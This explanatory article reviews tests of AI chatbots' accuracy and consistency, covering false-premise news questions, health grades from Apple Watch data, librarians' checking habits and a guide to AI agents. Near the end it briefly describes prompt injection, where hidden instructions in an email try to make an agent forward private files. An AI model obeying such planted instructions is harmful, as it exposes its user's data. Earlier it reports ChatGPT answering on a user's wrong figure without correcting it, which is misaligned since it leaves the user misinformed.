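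In a separate trial described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), the models did much worse when researchers put one false detail into each question. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70 percent and GPT-5's to 19 percent. People often make such mistakes. For *Can you trust AI?*, written for the British consumer organization Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an Isa, a tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the error.

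NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports better results on a different kind of false claim. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Fact-checkers had already investigated these stories, which may have made them easier to refute than a small error in a question about that day's news.

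This success rate isn't comparable to Fowler's scores either, because NPR checked only whether an answer rejected the false story, not whether every sentence in it was accurate. But NPR also tested ordinary search engines, which none of the reports on the librarians' test mention. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots.

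The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while the summaries on Microsoft's Bing usually didn't. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, in which about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews lacked support from their cited sources. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

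## What Fowler concluded about relying on chatbots

### A tool for each task

Fowler's column "ChatGPT is overrated" recommends three tools, none of them ChatGPT. In the passages that *The AI Fight Club (Washington Post)* reproduces, he uses Claude for writing, editing and working with documents; Google's AI Mode for research and quick answers; and Gemini for images.

The title is harsher on ChatGPT than the test results are. ChatGPT came second in the librarians' test and led in two of the four subjects in the document test, though it finished fourth of five in the email test. It is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to learn only one tool, even if a better one exists for most tasks. Fowler's advice suits people who don't mind switching between tools.

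Fowler's advice is also less detailed than his results. He chose Claude for documents, but ChatGPT did better on the novel, so a student reading a novel had reason to use ChatGPT instead. AI Mode's lead over ChatGPT was small, and Fowler supports it with only one question, about mastitis, where AI Mode gave the currently recommended treatments. He has better grounds for calling AI Overviews "far less reliable", since they finished at least 8.9 points behind AI Mode.

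Fowler is most emphatic about images, saying Gemini "trounced the competition in every test I devised". His example is the photograph from which Gemini removed one of two people. The photojournalist David Carson couldn't tell that AI had produced the result, so most other people would probably have been fooled too.

But a convincing edit can still be inaccurate. The camera never recorded what was behind the person removed from the photo, so Gemini had to make it up. That hardly matters in a holiday picture, but a newspaper couldn't print the result as a record of the scene. The forged photographer's signature that annoyed the panel was also made up, and it was more harmful.

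### The librarians' advice

The winner of the search test scored only 60.2 out of 100, so even people who choose the best tool will have many errors to catch. Fowler also got some advice from the three librarians on how to question a chatbot and check its answers, and Jordan News repeats that advice.

They recommended being very specific. Chris Markman said that nine times out of ten, people want something two or three layers deeper than their first question. A librarian would ask follow-up questions, but most AI tools didn't, so users had to add the time period, examples or limits themselves. For instance, a question about rent increases could return another state's rules, or last year's. Naming the city and the year makes that less likely, but a chatbot can still invent a rule for that city. A wrong detail in the question can also do harm, as it did in the news study whose questions included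 false details.

Sharesly Rodriguez suggested asking the tool to discuss the opposing view, point out weaknesses in its reasoning, or name possible biases. This can reveal an argument the first answer left out, but the criticism comes from the same model and may repeat its mistakes.

Opening the cited sources catches inventions and misreadings. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper he had co-written. Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The paper analyzed poems about environmental change from two community groups and didn't study memory. Illingworth noticed the error because the work was his own, but anyone who opened the paper could have found it. He now asks for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes.

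A source can support an answer and still be wrong. Jordan News warns that AI tools often rely on blogs, poor news sites and pages written to rank highly in search results, and it considers citations of Reddit or X a warning sign, so it helps to check who wrote a page as well as what it says. Checking the cited pages also won't reveal an important fact that the answer omitted. Some of the best sources are hard to open because publishers restrict access to much scientific research. For questions that depend on this research, Rodriguez recommends a human librarian with access to the right databases.

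Checking dates would have helped with the outdated answers about mastitis, but a recent page can still repeat old advice. A clinic might republish its page on breast infections every year without changing the treatment it recommends, so for medical advice the date of the underlying guideline matters more than the date on the page.

The librarians also suggested asking several AI tools the same question. Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, but agreement is less informative than it looks. Suppose two tools each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four questions, and they may give different wrong answers to those. If they rely on the same outdated pages, they could give the same wrong answers to all 20.

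Different chatbots sometimes make the same mistake. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published articles on the claims. On the mastitis question, a user who went with the majority could have rejected AI Mode's correct answer. When chatbots disagree, opening their sources is safer than going with the majority.

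Markman's last piece of advice was to know enough about a subject to spot mistakes. Such knowledge can catch errors that the other habits miss, including omissions. But people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject. Trevor Watkins suggested asking a librarian in such cases, and many public and university libraries answer questions online.

### An F for Fowler's heart

These habits were less useful to Fowler in January 2026, when he asked a chatbot a question about himself that no web page could answer. OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT Health, a separate section of ChatGPT for health questions. Starting on 7 January, it could read data from Apple's Health app, according to Cult of Mac's *This guy fed years of Apple Watch health data to ChatGPT*. Fowler joined the waiting list and gave ChatGPT Health a decade of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million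 heartbeat measurements. KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* dates his column on the results to 26 January, nine days before the Post laid him off.

He asked ChatGPT to grade his cardiovascular health over the decade from A to F, score its components, and evaluate his longevity. It gave him an F but declined to say how long he would live. According to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health*, it also told him that the grade was based only on the watch data and that his medical records could make it more useful. He added them, and the grade rose to a D.

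MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* recounts that when Fowler repeated the question several times, ChatGPT gave him grades ranging from F to B. It also kept forgetting his age and gender, although it had access to his records. Claude gave him a C.

Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. The doctor said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless". Ticong (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* that both chatbots relied heavily on the watch's estimates, including heart-rate variability and VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Topol objected that these measures vary with the device, its calibration and the circumstances, and that doctors rarely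 judge heart health by one of them alone.

The doctor later ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a fat-carrying particle linked to heart disease. Fowler complained that neither chatbot had suggested it, although both had given him poor grades. MedCity News wondered whether he needed the test or whether the doctor ordered it partly to reassure him. Either way, the doctor named something Fowler could measure, which is more useful than a letter grade.

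OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their health tools aren't meant to replace doctors or provide diagnoses. OpenAI said it was working to make the answers more consistent, and its vice president Ashley Alexander said the waiting list let the company learn and improve the product before a wider release. A limited release does reduce the number of people who could be misled. The claim that the tools aren't meant to diagnose is less convincing, because a patient who reads "F" next to "cardiovascular health" will probably take it as a judgment on his heart, even if the company says it isn't a diagnosis. Topol thought chatbots shouldn't give grades if they couldn't assess the data accurately. He worried about false reassurance for unhealthy people as much as about needless fear.

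### What a test on one person can show

One person's data is enough to show that ChatGPT Health could give very different grades for the same heart, but not how often it graded badly. The data also can't show that Claude was more accurate, because Claude's C falls within the range that ChatGPT gave, and the reports don't mention any repeated requests to Claude.

MedCity News contrasted Fowler's experience with a much better one, which Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US government's health insurance agency, described at a conference. Her daughter Morgan has had a rare autoimmune disease since childhood. A trial of a new treatment had rejected Morgan because her records also listed ulcerative colitis. Morgan uploaded the records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial. It pointed her back to the same one, with the explanation that she probably had a milder form of colitis that wouldn't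 exclude her. It also found an overlooked recommendation in an old report on her tonsils to check for autoimmune disease.

This is also only one case, told by an official who was promoting health technology, and MedCity News doesn't report whether the trial's doctors accepted the new diagnosis. But the two stories are compatible because the tasks were different. Morgan needed something found in a huge set of records, and a doctor can check a report on her tonsils by reading it. Fowler asked for a verdict, and a doctor couldn't check the F he received that way. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, spoke on the same panel and expected patients to end up with tools more specific to them than a general chatbot. Gleason herself said people should use today's tools with a doctor or other provider.

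Measuring how often chatbots fail takes many questions. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports on a test of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". Ticong cites another study, on questions involving uncertain diagnoses, in which ChatGPT scored 53.3 percent and Claude 57.7 percent. Doctors training in family medicine scored higher, at 61 to 63 percent, but still missed more than a third of the questions.

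### One good answer and the next

If Fowler had asked ChatGPT only once and received the B, he might have been reassured and written no column. A single answer doesn't show how much the next one will differ. The only way to find out is to ask again, preferably in a new conversation so that the chatbot can't copy its earlier answer. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Fowler's doctor would have considered an F wrong even if the chatbot had given it every time.

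Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* scores consistency and factual accuracy separately. For ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day, then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They also judged whether the answers were up to date, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

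Those results are much better than Fowler's experience with ChatGPT Health, perhaps because Full Fact's questions had benchmark answers that a chatbot could find. A chatbot can check the rules on voter ID on the same official page each day, but there is no official page on the state of Fowler's heart.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently 18 models handled tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They arranged 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions and ran them repeatedly. They then compared how often a model was right on a single try with how often it stayed right across repeated tries and small changes to the task.

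The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. They solved every family when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged only 85.8 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top score went to a rival's model, not one of Google's own. Some smaller models did far worse, and one was consistently right on just 18.6 percent of the families.

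Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. If a model has a 97 percent chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97^4) and ten in a row about 74 percent of the time. Someone who asks ten easy questions a day would get at least one wrong answer on about one day in four. In practice, errors cluster on certain kinds of question, so some users would see more of them and others almost none.

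Ordinary easy questions should produce fewer errors than these, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had gotten wrong. The errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The librarians named image analysis as a weakness in 2025, and a user who asks a chatbot to read a chart should still check the numbers.

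### How the recommendations have aged

Companies have since replaced the models behind the chatbots Fowler recommended, and the most capable AI products now do more than answer questions. *An opinionated guide to which AI to use to do stuff* (Mollick, July 2026) put agents ahead of chat. Agents are AI systems that can plan, use a computer and carry out long tasks by themselves. Mollick thought even the free chatbots were good enough for recipes, letters and other low-stakes requests, and that people should pick the one they liked. That makes Fowler's ranking of chatbots for writing emails less important, though Mollick still preferred to write his own.

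For medical or legal questions, Fowler recommended the most advanced versions of Claude or ChatGPT, which cost money but make fewer errors. His search test covered only free versions, so its scores are weak evidence of how the paid ones perform.

Mollick offered the same two choices, Claude or ChatGPT, at $20 a month, to people who wanted an agent for serious work. He no longer suggested Gemini as a main tool, because Google had no comparable agent. In a post about the new edition of Mollick's guide, Willison (2026) noted that a year earlier it had covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and had been "all about chat". The tool that Fowler called overrated was now one of Mollick's top two, while Google, which made two of Fowler's picks, was no longer included. However, the two writers were judging different work, and Mollick relied on his own experience instead of a panel.

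Some of Fowler's choices have lasted better than others. Claude remained a strong choice for documents, but it was no longer the only tool that had handled them without inventing anything. Mollick gave ChatGPT's agent the full text of his new book, already professionally edited and proofread, and it spent 30 minutes checking the text and 195 references. As the book's author, he was well placed to notice mistakes, and he found no invented page numbers or quotations in the agent's notes, only too many petty objections. For research with many sources, he preferred Gemini Notebook, a Google tool that Fowler's column, as quoted, doesn't mention.

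Gemini's advantage in images had also narrowed. OpenAI released a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, and Mollick described Google's and OpenAI's image generators as "really great". Claude still had no image generator and would try to draw pictures with computer code when asked for one. Mollick's own advice was soon out of date too, because by 18 September, when Mollick (2026) praised GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in *The Overhang*, the companies that make them had moved on from the models in his July guide.

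The librarians' habits have outlasted the rankings because they don't depend on a particular model, but some are harder to follow with agents. Few people will open 195 references to check an agent's work. Running the same long job on a second agent can also use up a monthly allowance, while a second chatbot answer in 2025 was free.

Agents also need the user's approval for some actions, a check that Fowler's chatbots didn't require. Mollick asked two agents to prepare a seminar and answer related messages. ChatGPT, which he had once given permission to send email, sent a reply to a colleague. Claude, which he had told to ask first, only drafted one. An email can also contain hidden instructions meant to trick an agent into forwarding private files, which is known as prompt injection. Mollick advises leaving the approval settings on for anything that sends, spends or deletes, so that the user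 can catch a mistake before the agent acts on it.
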